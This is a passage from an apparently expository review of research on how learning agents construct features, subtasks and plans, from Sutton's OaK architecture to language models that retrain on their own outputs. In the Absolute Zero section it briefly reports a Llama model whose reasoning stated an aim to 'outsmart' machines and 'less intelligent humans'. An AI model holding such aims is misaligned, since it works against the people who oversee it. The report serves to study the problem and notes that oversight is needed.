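The earlier score differed in two other ways. It measured how far a unit's activity departs from its average, because a constant term in the estimate can replace any constant contribution. By this measure, all three docking features have a utility of zero at the charger, since they are always on there, while the light scores well as soon as it has some weight. The earlier score also divided by the total size of the unit's incoming weights, since a unit with small incoming weights can change more quickly. In an ablation test, which removes one component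 at a time, every component was important for the best performance. The later paper's algorithm used the simpler score and still kept networks able to learn through long sequences of tasks.

Some features would score poorly under either version. Under the simple score, the staircase detector's utility jumps by 0.1 when the feature is active, but the increase decays to less than 0.001 after 500 inactive steps. Only the low replacement rate protects it. The simple score also doesn't measure whether a feature's contributions help. Two identical features with weights of 5 and −5 cancel exactly, yet both would have high utilities and avoid replacement.

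### Replacing auxiliary predictions

Auxiliary predictions must also be chosen carefully, because a bad one can lead features to represent irrelevant parts of the input. Rafiee, Ghiassian and colleagues (2022) extended the method to these predictions in *Auxiliary Task Discovery Through Generate-and-Test*. In their experiments, each auxiliary task is to reach a certain place, called the subgoal, in as few steps as possible. The agent learns the value of each action for reaching the subgoal, alongside the values for its main task.

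When errors from every task shape every feature, it is hard to tell which task produced a useful one. Rafiee and colleagues solved this by assigning each feature to a single task. All tasks can use the feature, but only errors from its own task can change its incoming weights. A feature's utility is its average activity times the total size of its outgoing weights to the main task, and a task's utility is the sum of the utilities of its assigned features.

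They first checked whether this score separated good tasks from bad ones in a small grid of four rooms, where they chose hallways as good subgoals and corners as bad ones. The hallway tasks sped up learning and received much higher utilities. The corner tasks slowed early learning and led to worse final performance than the hallway tasks. The hallway agent had 43 hidden units and the agent with no auxiliary tasks had 50, which kept their number of weights roughly equal, so the hallway agent's advantage did not come from a larger network.

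In a further check, the researchers used all 39 open cells as subgoals at once, and cells in the two rooms nearest the goal received higher utility scores. In separate runs, they gave the agent five subgoals from one room at a time, and subgoals from those same two rooms sped up learning. These runs did not depend on the utility score, so they are good evidence that a high score identifies tasks that help.

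Rafiee and colleagues tested the full search in the four rooms, a larger grid maze and a game in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles. The agent had five auxiliary tasks in the grids and four in the ball game. Every 500 steps, it replaced the task that had the lowest utility with a new one based on a random subgoal. They set the age threshold to zero, but each new task still had 500 steps before its first test.

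Over 30 runs in each environment, this agent outperformed both an agent with no auxiliary tasks and one with fixed random tasks. In the four rooms it learned more slowly than the agent with hallway tasks, because it had to search for good subgoals first. An agent that replaced its tasks at random, ignoring their utilities, did worse than the agent with fixed random tasks. The gain therefore depended on choosing which tasks to discard.

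Rafiee and colleagues see generate-and-test as a complement to the meta-gradients that Veeriah and colleagues used to discover questions, and one that needs less computation. They suggest finding promising tasks by generate-and-test and then refining them with meta-gradients, but they did not try the combination.

### Better proposals than random ones

Random proposals are easy to make, but nothing directs them toward what the agent needs. A few dozen draws from 39 possible subgoals will probably include some good ones. However, in a network that processes camera images, a random unit is very unlikely to respond to one small light, and a test can only select from what the agent proposes.

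Gradient descent makes this less serious, because it can refine a proposal that is only roughly right. A unit that responds weakly to the light, along with much else, could come to respond mainly to the light. Sutton's plan to keep adding random units relies on gradient descent to refine them. Whether this is enough depends on how often a random unit starts close enough to a useful feature for gradient descent to improve it, which is likely to vary widely between problems.

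The alternative, which Selfridge had already proposed, is to build new features from useful old ones. Rafiee and colleagues tested a version of this. Their second generator takes the features with the highest utility among those shaped by the main task and creates a new auxiliary task for each, in which the agent learns to maximize that feature. The earlier UNREAL agent also learned to maximize hidden units, but they were not selected by utility.

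The agent with this generator outperformed the one with no auxiliary tasks in all three environments. It had no advantage in the first few episodes, whereas random subgoals helped from early on. Rafiee and colleagues suspect that early features are not yet useful, so tasks built from them are more or less arbitrary. If so, a proposer guided by utility needs a period of ordinary learning before it can propose useful tasks.

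This is evidence that such a proposer can work, but not that it is better than a random one, because the two generators ran under different settings. In the maze, for example, the random generator had five tasks and replaced one every 500 steps, while the guided one had eight and made replacements every 2,000 steps. Rafiee and colleagues argue that the guided generator should scale better because the number of possible subgoals grows with the size of the observation space. They left tests in environments where random subgoals would be hopeless for later work.

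*Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2025) searches for whole representations instead of single features. An evolutionary search, which makes new candidates by varying successful ones, first looks for good patterns of activity in a network's intermediate layers. Gradient descent then trains the network to reproduce those patterns. On MNIST and CIFAR, two standard sets of small images, performance improved with more computation before levelling off, and it approached that of ordinary gradient descent. Evolutionary search can evidently find usable representations in this setting. But ordinary training already does well on these images, so they are a poor test of whether the search can find representations that gradient descent misses.

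Breeding new features from useful ones also keeps the weakness of Selfridge's scheme, which would discard two features that predict reward only in combination. Proposing features at random has at least some chance of producing the combination. An agent could reserve some proposals for random units, though this would slow its progress where the scores are reliable.

A proposer can also use the remaining errors to choose new features. At the chargers, one that looked for inputs matching the sign of the errors would find the light directly, but it would also find coincidences. Suppose a camera supplies a million on-or-off inputs, each independent of the charger and on half the time. After 20 dockings, the chance that a given input has matched the errors every time is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so about one input should match perfectly by chance. Ten more dockings would probably break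 that match. A proposer guided by errors therefore still needs a tester and a protection period, and the more inputs it searches, the more experience it needs before its best match is good evidence of a real relationship.

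## How the OaK architecture turns features into subtasks, skills and plans

The methods described so far keep a feature if it helps the agent predict. In the OaK architecture, Richard Sutton's design for a complete agent, the agent can also use a feature as a goal. For example, "charger in view" describes a robot's situation, and the robot can try to make it true. Once it has learned how, it has a skill. If it also learns where the skill leads and how much effort it takes, it can plan a trip across the house in a few large steps instead of thousands of small movements.

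OaK stands for "Options and Knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as following the wall until the charger comes into view. The knowledge is what the agent learns about the results of following its options. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk by Sutton, every component of the agent learns continually, and every weight has its own learned step size, as in IDBD. The agent also keeps creating new abstractions in five steps:

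1. Construct a feature.
2. Pose a subtask, a goal the agent sets itself, here to reach a situation in which the feature is high.
3. Learn an option that solves the subtask.
4. Learn a model that predicts the option's results.
5. Plan with the model.

Sutton wants the results of planning to influence which features the agent builds next. Rafiee and colleagues had already turned useful features into tasks, but their agent used those tasks only to shape its features. An OaK agent would keep the behaviour it learns from each task and use it to plan.

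### Posing a subtask

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the last four steps in detail. In their version, the subtask for feature i is to collect as much of the ordinary reward as possible and to stop where feature i is high. The agent's incentive to stop there is a stopping value:

zᵢ(s) = V(s) − wᵢxᵢ(s) + bᵢxᵢ(s)

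Here V(s) is the agent's ordinary value estimate, a weighted sum of its features. The feature's level is xᵢ(s), its current weight is wᵢ, and bᵢ is the bonus weight, which is larger than wᵢ. The formula replaces wᵢ with bᵢ and leaves the rest of the estimate unchanged. Where the feature is zero, stopping is worth V(s).

At the charger, all three of the robot's features are on, with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the value is their sum, 0.7. If a bonus weight of 0.9 replaces the 0.5 for "charger in view", stopping there is worth 0.7 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.1.

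Sutton and colleagues set the bonus weight to one of the largest values the feature's weight has taken. If the bonus weight equalled the current weight, the subtask would be the same as the main task. The weight of "charger in view" might rise to 0.9 in a week of heavy cleaning and fall to 0.1 when the family is away. If the robot practises as if the weight were high, it will have the skill ready for the next busy week. The researchers see no point in a subtask for a feature whose weight never changes, because the agent can learn that weight once and never have to revise it through planning.

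Many earlier methods left the original reward out of the subtask. A shortest-path subtask, for example, charges the agent 1 for every step, so its solution is the quickest route whatever happens on the way. Suppose the robot can reach the charger in three steps, but the second crosses a rug that jams its brush, for a reward of −1. A detour takes six steps and costs nothing. With γ at 0.9, and the stopping value discounted once for each step after the first, the two routes are worth:

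- detour: 0.9⁵ × 1.1 ≈ 0.65
- direct route: −0.9 + 0.9² × 1.1 ≈ −0.01

With the reward-respecting subtask, the robot therefore learns to take the detour, while with the shortest-path subtask it learns to cross the rug. The detour is the more useful skill, because plans made to earn reward will seldom cross the rug.

This depends on the size of the bonus. With a bonus weight of 10, stopping at the charger is worth 10.2. The direct route then scores about 7.4 and the detour about 6.0, so the robot goes over the rug. In this example, the robot's preference switches from the detour to the direct route at a bonus weight of about 3.9.

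### Learning the option, its model and a plan

The agent learns an option from the TD error, except that if the option stops in the new situation, the stopping value replaces the discounted value estimate. The errors adjust both an estimate of the subtask's value and how the option chooses actions. The option stops as soon as the stopping value is at least as high as the estimated value of continuing.

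The robot can learn about many options from the same experience instead of practising each one separately. It does this by giving each step more weight for the options that were likely to take that action. A single cleaning run can then teach it how to find both the charger and a clear floor.

A model of an option has two parts. One predicts the discounted reward the agent will collect while the option runs. The other predicts the average level of each feature when the option stops, discounted by how long the option takes. Earlier work on value equivalence implies that these averages are all the planner needs if the value is a weighted sum of the features.

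Suppose the robot is in the far room, where only "battery low" is on, so its value estimate is 0.2. The detour option ends six steps later with all three features on. Its model predicts a reward of 0 along the way and a discounted level of 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 for each feature. The planner applies the ordinary weights, without the bonus, and gets 0.53 × 0.7 ≈ 0.37. A single movement that leaves the robot in the far room with the same features gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

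The planner takes the larger number and moves its estimate for the far room from 0.2 toward 0.37. It uses the difference to adjust the weights, as it would a TD error. A single look-ahead has linked the far room to a charger six steps away. If the planner used single movements, it would have to pass the same information back one step at a time.

Option models can take a lot of memory and computation. With d features, the simplest kind needs d² weights to predict the features and another d to predict the reward. One option with 72 features needs a manageable 5,256 weights. An agent with 1,000 features and an option for each would need about a billion, so it would have to limit which features get a subtask.

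### The experiments in grids of rooms

Sutton and colleagues first tested these steps in a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the far room and −1 for each step that ended in a field between the start and the hallway. With γ at 0.99, the best route went around the field and had a value of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843.

The agent learned the hallway option from random wandering. It then learned models of that option and of the four primitive actions (up, down, left and right) from another 50,000 random steps. It then planned from scratch, and the researchers counted how many look-aheads it needed before its value estimate for the start became accurate. Planning was much faster with the reward-respecting option than with primitive actions alone, but a shortest-path option to the same hallway made it slower than having no option. The shortest-path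 option adds a look-ahead to every update, and its path through the field is rarely part of a good plan.

They then varied the bonus weight for the hallway:

| Bonus weight | What the option learned | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Avoid the field, then head more for the goal than for the hallway | Fastest at first, held back later |
| 1 | Go around the field to the hallway | Much faster than with the shortest-path option |
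| 10 | Something between a detour and a direct path | Kept most of the advantage |
| 100 | Take the shortest path, through the field | About as slow as with the shortest-path option |

So the method tolerates a fairly wide range of bonus weights, though a very large bonus turns it back into the shortest-path method.

Sutton and colleagues compared four ways of making options in a larger grid with four rooms and four hallways. Each move went in the intended direction two-thirds of the time and in each of the other three directions one-ninth of the time. Reward-respecting and shortest-path options both aimed for the four hallways. Eigenoptions ignore the reward and follow patterns in how places in the environment connect. The option-critic method starts with random options and improves them by following the gradient of the main-task reward.

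Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, eigenoptions and option-critic options. Planning with primitive actions alone started more slowly than with eigenoptions but ended slightly ahead of every other method, though Sutton and colleagues caution that this lead may not be significant. The scores are the planner's own estimates, and for many of the methods they slightly exceeded the highest value any policy could achieve, probably because taking the maximum of several noisy predictions tends to produce overestimates.

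The most informative comparison is between reward-respecting and shortest-path options, because both had the same hallways as targets, an advantage that eigenoptions and option-critic options lacked. Option-critic options also respect the original reward but still came last, so using that reward isn't enough. Sutton and colleagues traced the problem to these options becoming accurate only in situations they usually visit, whereas the planner sampled situations from the whole grid.

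These results measure planning time and leave out the experience needed to learn the options and models. In the two-room grid, the option's model took about 20,000 training steps to make planning close to optimal. An agent with one fixed task might do better to use those steps on the task itself. Sutton and colleagues assume that an agent's models will stay accurate while its values keep changing, so it can reuse them many times. That is plausible for a robot whose house stays the same while its chores vary, but they did not test it by changing the reward after the agent had learned the models.

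The experiments also left out the parts of the cycle that matter most for a self-improving representation. The researchers supplied the features and chose the hallways as targets. Each feature was "the agent is in this cell", so attaining it meant reaching that cell. A feature such as "charger in view" can be true in many places, and the experiments did not test how well the method handles such features. The steps ran one after another instead of together, and Sutton and colleagues left feedback from planning to feature construction for future work. They described subtasks for attaining features as arguably the most novel and the most unproved of their ideas.

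### Sending credit back to the features

The same paper does suggest what signal the missing path would carry. It defines a useful option as one whose model gives the highest value in some situation and so affects planning. In the far room, the detour option had the higher value, 0.37 to 0.18. The agent could credit the option for that result, and then credit "charger in view", the feature behind it. Features with the most credit would get subtasks and be used to build new features.

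For example, the robot might combine its battery gauge with the detour option's predicted duration to make a feature for "can still reach the charger". It could then learn an option that keeps that feature on while it cleans. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"* describes this as a self-reinforcing loop, in which features that help with planning become the basis for more abstract ones. Sutton believes only computing power would limit the loop.

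However, credit from planning would arrive late. The indicator-light feature needed about 50 dockings to be shown useful as a predictor. To be shown useful in planning, it would also need an option and a model good enough to be chosen over the alternatives. The agent would have to protect new features for longer, and so keep more unproven ones at any time.

Features may also change while the agent is judging them. If gradient descent adjusts "charger in view" until it responds only to chargers with a lit indicator, the old option stops in the wrong places and its model predicts the wrong features. Any credit the feature earned in planning was for its earlier version. OaK's separate step sizes could slow learning in established features, which would help but would also make those features harder to improve.

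The agent must also decide which situations to plan from, a problem called search control. An option can earn credit only in situations the agent plans from, so if the robot never plans from the far room, the detour option will look useless. Sutton and colleagues want the effectiveness of planning, as assessed through search control, to determine which features get options, but they note that the methods for this are "yet to be invented".

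### How much of the design exists

In a keynote at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference, Sutton divided the agent's work into eight parts that run in parallel. Besides the five steps above, the agent has to learn its main policy and value function, rank its features, and keep records of how useful everything is so that it can discard what it doesn't need. He graded the parts on a scale with four levels:

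- It seems done.
- It would be done if continual deep learning and meta-learning worked.
- There are lots of ideas for it but no specific proposal.
- It seems easy but has to wait for the rest.

The published work gives an exact formula for posing a subtask. It suggests that the main gaps are in the other steps. Existing algorithms can learn options and models when the features are fixed, but they would need stable continual learning once the features start to change. There are several competing methods for constructing features, including random units, breeding and meta-gradients, and none is clearly best. Ways of discarding useless features, options and models can't be tested properly until an agent produces a steady supply of candidates.

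Cole (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reported in July that Sutton and Khurram Javed had left the research company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, which was still in its earliest stages. According to its website, the lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, and its long-term target is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts.

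A few days later, Sutton presented OaK at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, a Chinese news report on the talk, writes that the design forms a closed loop in theory but that Sutton admitted it cannot be built yet. He thought artificial general intelligence might be 5, 10 or even 20 years away. He also said a model should answer questions such as "if I take this job, will I be happy?", so he expects the abstractions to cover much more than hallways in a grid.

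He sounded more confident in the Sequoia Capital interview, where he said that he and Javed had "a vision and inklings" of how every step could work. They hope to have much better continual deep learning within a couple of years. Javed expects results to get worse before they get better, because a new approach will not match the best existing systems at first. He may well be right, but then outsiders could learn little from weak early results about whether the approach is working.

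*oak_architecture* is a Python framework that divides an agent into four modules, for perception, values, the policy and the transition model. On every step, the agent updates these modules, proposes and ranks features, turns the best ones into subtasks, plans, acts and removes what it no longer needs. The framework also passes usefulness scores back to the routine that proposes and ranks features.

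Users of the framework have to write the learning methods themselves. The default routine for adapting step sizes does nothing, and the guide suggests starting with a fixed list of features and no subtasks. The framework specifies the order of operations, but not how to construct a good feature or divide credit.

### Recent systems that close part of the cycle

Researchers outside Oak Lab have built agents that carry out several of the steps together. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentOWL, an agent that learns options and a model of their effects at the same time. It receives a sequence of goals, such as touching a particular ladder in a video game, and learns an option for each. An option can call options learned earlier, so a short top-level plan can produce a long sequence of actions.

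AgentOWL's model predicts only which goals will be true when an option ends, rather than the whole screen. A language model writes many short programs to make these predictions, and the agent learns how much weight to give each program from the transitions it has seen. The model needs a full situation to predict the result of a second option, so it draws one from past experience that fits the goals predicted for the first. This is an approximation because the drawn situation may differ from the real one in ways that matter.

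The agent trains a policy inside this model and at first uses it to decide what to try in the real environment. It gradually shifts to a second policy trained on real experience, so an error in the model can mislead exploration without persisting in the final behaviour. When the agent is stuck, the language model picks a goal the agent can already achieve as a stepping stone.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested AgentOWL on three Atari games that are hard to explore and on a simulated robot arm that stacks blocks. An option counted as mastered when it succeeded in more than half of its latest 100 attempts. Over three runs in each environment, AgentOWL mastered more options than the competing agents for most of training. Some competitors learned faster at first but levelled off much earlier.

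Two smaller tests show what the agent gains from reusing skills. In the game Private Eye, the researchers moved the starting point, and AgentOWL's success on three goals it had already mastered fell to 2%, 1% and 26%. After it learned one new option for returning to the usual start, it reached all three goals every time, with no further training on them. In the block task, it trained on 15 of 16 starting layouts. On the remaining layout, it succeeded in all 100 attempts, compared with 73% for a standard deep reinforcement-learning agent. On the familiar layouts, AgentOWL scored 98% and the standard agent 96%. The new layout combined two block positions that AgentOWL had already practised with separately, so this tests only its ability to recombine skills.

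AgentOWL doesn't construct its own features. It starts with a list of objects and their positions, and the features in its model are the goals it receives. People chose those goals for the Atari games, and a language model listed them for the robot arm. The agent can add options that combine the goals in new ways, but nothing it learns from planning adds a new kind of goal.

*Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) starts from the other end of the cycle, with an agent that finds its own subgoals in images. The agent learns to estimate how novel each image is, and when the estimate suddenly rises, it looks for the parts of the image responsible. In simple environments, it replaces one part at a time with its counterpart from a less novel image and checks how far the estimate falls. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, it traces the estimate back to individual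 pixels instead.

The agent then builds a test that checks only the relevant parts, and creates a new option whose goal is to reach a situation that passes the test. One test in Montezuma's Revenge checked only whether the player was in a certain area of the screen, and it passed in several rooms. The typical test in that game passed in about 71 different situations.

Bagaria and colleagues compared this agent with a version whose subgoals had to match the whole image and with two agents that learn no options, one of which also seeks novelty. Over five runs in each of three environments, the agent with selective subgoals had the best final performance. In two of the three, the whole-image version did worse than the novelty-seeking agent without options, so options seem to help here mainly when their goals leave out irrelevant detail. This is some evidence for a part of OaK that Sutton and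 colleagues could not test when each feature stood for a single cell.

The candidate features still came from outside the agent. Standard image-processing software supplied them in the simpler environments, and a pretrained model that divides images into objects supplied them in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent chose among these candidates by novelty, which can be misleading. Some of its subgoals depended on moving enemies the player cannot control. Its options also ignored the game's reward while they ran, as shortest-path options do.

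It has no model for planning, either. It picks options by their past reward and by how promising their end points are for exploration. Bagaria and colleagues suggest adding planning with an abstract model, which is roughly what AgentOWL has. An agent that combined the two would discover its subgoals and plan with them. To complete the cycle, it would also have to learn its own candidate features and use planning results to decide which to build.

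### Whether any system learns a model and plans with it

MuZero learns a model and then plans with it, which contradicts Sutton's broad claim in the Sequoia Capital interview that no system does this. He acknowledged at the time that there might be a counterexample, and he excluded AlphaGo and theorem-proving systems because people supply the rules.

Dreamer, a series of agents from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, is another counterexample. It learns a model that predicts how its internal features will change, and it trains its policy on experience imagined inside that model. Sutton and colleagues define planning as converting a model into improvements in the policy and, usually, the value function. Dreamer's training does this, even though Dreamer doesn't search for a plan before each move. The grid experiments by Sutton and colleagues are also a counterexample, since the agent learned its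 models from random wandering and then planned with them.

Javed's narrower claim, about self-discovered abstractions, is harder to refute. He gave the example of elite athletes, who develop abstractions that nobody gave them, such as private terms for very specific things they do, or skills that have no name.

MuZero and Dreamer discover their own features, but their models predict only one step at a time. The models used by AgentOWL and by Sutton and colleagues can predict the result of many steps at once, but the goals of their options came from people or a language model.

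Deep skill graphs, an earlier method that Bagaria and colleagues cite, come closer to being a counterexample to Javed's claim. The method discovers skills for both exploration and planning, but each subgoal is a small region around one particular situation, so the skills don't carry over to situations that differ only in irrelevant ways. Whether it counts as a counterexample depends on how general one expects an abstraction to be. Javed's claim is easiest to defend if it refers to an agent that builds general features from its own experience, turns them into skills, and plans with models of those skills.

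It is less clear how much an agent loses by planning only one step at a time. MuZero became superhuman at Go that way, and in the four-room grid the primitive actions eventually did as well as any set of options. These cases suggest that options save computation but add no new ability. Piriyakulkij and colleagues argue that the saving can determine whether an agent learns a task at all, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the task. Their competing agents never found a sequence that reached the harder goals. But none of those agents had a model, so we can't tell from these results whether AgentOWL succeeded because its model skips over steps or because it had a model at all.

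## Language models that retrain on their own outputs

The agents described so far learned from games, grids and simulated robots. A large language model starts with a huge stock of features, which it acquired by learning to predict the next word, or part of a word, in vast amounts of text. Developers can then train it further on text it writes itself, in a cycle of three steps:

1. The model writes something, such as an answer, a new problem or a set of study notes.
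2. A verifier scores it. A verifier is whatever judges a system's outputs, such as a program that runs code, a set of exam questions or the model itself.
3. Training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring text more likely.

Retraining a language model on its own outputs updates the weights that compute its features, so it can change those features as well as the model's choice of words. The model then uses the changed features to write the next batch of outputs.

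### From a score to a change in the weights

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. For each token it wrote, backpropagation finds the change in every weight that would have made that token more probable. Training applies this change in proportion to the answer's advantage, which measures how its score compares with the average. One widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, takes the average over several answers to the same question:

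advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a question ten times and gets it right four times, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. If all ten answers are right, or all ten are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

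Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including tokens that made no difference to the result. As with the docking robot's features, separating the tokens that helped from those that were merely present takes many more examples.

### Scoring notes by what the model learns from them

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that trains models to write their own training material. In its inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which in the main experiment is a list of the passage's implications. SEAL trains a copy of the model on the passage and the self-edit, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the text. In the outer loop, SEAL picks the self-edit that raised the score most and trains the original model to write similar ones.

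SEAL evaluates the model's notes, or self-edits, by their effect on later learning, much as Veeriah and colleagues evaluated auxiliary questions. But it tries several self-edits and keeps the best instead of computing a meta-gradient. The outer loop trains the model to write better notes and discards the copies that learned the individual passages.

Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, using 50 passages per round and five self-edits per passage. They then tested it on new passages, one at a time or 200 together:

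| Training material | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's notes before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's notes after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The outer loop added 7.3 points with one passage and 2.8 points with 200. Much of the remaining improvement came from simply writing notes. Further rounds brought diminishing returns, and Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model had quickly settled on a style that breaks a passage into easily learned facts. Progress would naturally slow at that point, because notes that already cover a passage's facts are hard to improve.

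In another experiment, SEAL chose how to vary the examples in visual puzzles and how to set the training, including the learning rate. Its success rate rose from 20% before outer-loop training to 72.5% after it. The test used only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so 72.5% means 29 successes out of 40. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best hand-made settings, so the result shows that SEAL can find settings known to work, but not whether it can find better ones.

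Scoring a self-edit takes a lot of compute because it requires training and testing a copy of the model. At 30 to 45 seconds each, the 250 self-edits in a round would take two to three hours to score one after another. SEAL also requires questions with known answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest letting the model write these questions while it can still see the passage, but the model would then supply more of the evidence used to judge it.

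In SEAL, the model controls part of the process that forms its features, because it chooses what to train on, but it can't change the training procedure itself. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code that modifies the system. In practice, both SEAL and that follow-up restrict self-edits to training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then uses to update the weights.

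### Scoring answers by running code

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for people to supply problems or answers. The same model proposes programming tasks and solves them, and Python software checks the results. The model started with only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

Each task involves a program, an input and an output. For instance, a program might double a number and add 1, turning 3 into 7. The model practises three kinds of task:

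- Deduction: given the program and the 3, predict the 7.
- Abduction: given the program and the 7, find an input that produces it.
- Induction: given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

Before accepting a proposed program, the system checks that it runs, blocks certain risky software packages, and reruns it to check that the output stays the same. The model then attempts the task several times. The reward for proposing the task is 1 minus the success rate, or zero if the model always succeeds or always fails. This favours the hardest tasks that the model can sometimes solve. For example, a task solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, while one solved in seven of eight earns 0.125.

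Zhao and colleagues tested the models on human-written programming and mathematics problems. Training raised the combined average by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The 7-billion model reached 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-made problems. Most of its improvement was in mathematics, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the training used only code.

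Training ran continuously, so these gains can't be broken down by round. After 200 updates, the two larger models were still improving on tasks similar to their training tasks, while the smallest appeared to have levelled off.

Training the proposer contributed less than the design might suggest. In an ablation by Zhao and colleagues on a general-purpose model with 7 billion weights, the full method raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8. Training only the solving role, with no rewards for proposing, raised it to 45.4, about four-fifths of the full gain. Removing past tasks from the proposer's instructions reduced the average more, to 43.8, perhaps because the new tasks became less varied.

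Running a program gives the correct output however hard the program is to follow, so the reference answers stay reliable as tasks get harder. But this method checks only the final answer, and one Llama model trained this way generated reasoning that described the aim as "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that such training still needs human oversight.

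### Scoring answers by majority vote

There is no program to run for most problems written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, let the model create the answer key by voting. They start with two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The Challenger's reward is

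1 − 2 × |share of answers matching the label − ½|

minus a penalty for writing many similar problems. The formula gives 1 when half the answers match and 0 when they all do.

In each round, R-Zero updates the Challenger five times and has it write 8,000 problems. R-Zero keeps the problems on which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers match, then updates the Solver 15 times, rewarding it for giving the majority answer.

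The Solver can learn from labels it made itself because a vote among its answers is often right when a single answer is wrong, since different mistakes tend to produce different answers. Huang and colleagues checked samples of the problems, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. On problems from the first round, the starting model was right 48% of the time, but 79% of the labels were right. Training moves the Solver's individual answers toward the better answers its votes produce.

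Voting can also reinforce mistakes. If five of the ten answers give the same wrong result and three are right, the wrong result becomes the label, and training makes the right answer less likely. On problems from the third round, only 63% of the labels were right, compared with 45% of individual answers from the Solver that had finished two rounds. Voting's advantage over individual answers had shrunk from 31 percentage points to 18.

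Huang and colleagues also compared R-Zero with a version in which a single model played both roles. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics tests for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. This time they used Google's Gemini to check the labels, and it marked more of them as wrong than GPT-4o had.

| Round | Score, two models | Correct labels | Score, one model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
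| Start | 42.57 | – | 42.57 | – |
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.12 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

With two models, the score rose 6.6 points over the first three rounds, 5.5 of them in the first, then fell 2.6 points in the fourth. (Other tables in the paper list the third-round score as 49.07 and 49.93.) With one model, the score fell from the second round on. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model becomes overconfident when it writes and answers its own problems.

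Bad labels can't fully explain the decline, although VentureBeat reports that Huang acknowledged them as a fundamental problem for this kind of training. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after one round, when about 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-weight model was still improving in a round when 49% were. Huang and colleagues suggest that model collapse, the degradation of models trained on generated data, may also be involved.

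Later variants change which models vote or judge. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) pools answers from several versions of the Solver and also rewards the Challenger for problems on which those versions disagree. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a separate judge. Adding voters helps only if they make different mistakes, which is less likely when they all come from the same model.

Progress is also hard to judge from training scores when a system generates its own problems. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, the Solver's training score drops sharply each time new problems arrive. The score can drop just because the new problems are harder, so researchers need a fixed set of outside problems to see whether the model is improving.

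Having more reliable answers to train on seemed to make surprisingly little difference over three rounds. Huang and colleagues ran Absolute Zero on the same 4-billion-parameter model, and it averaged 46.4 on the mathematics tests, compared with 49.9 for R-Zero. The comparison favours R-Zero somewhat, since it trained on mathematics and Absolute Zero trained on code. Training on human-labelled problems produced an average of about 50.6, less than a point above R-Zero. If a model improves almost as much from its own unreliable labels as from human ones, training may mostly be bringing out abilities it already has.

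### New abilities or easier access to old ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right.

Suppose a model solves problem A on 20% of its attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 11% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, since its chance of solving B at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. The trained model can still solve only A.

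Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5, while the score for 256 attempts fell.

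Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25. Guessing is even less plausible in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

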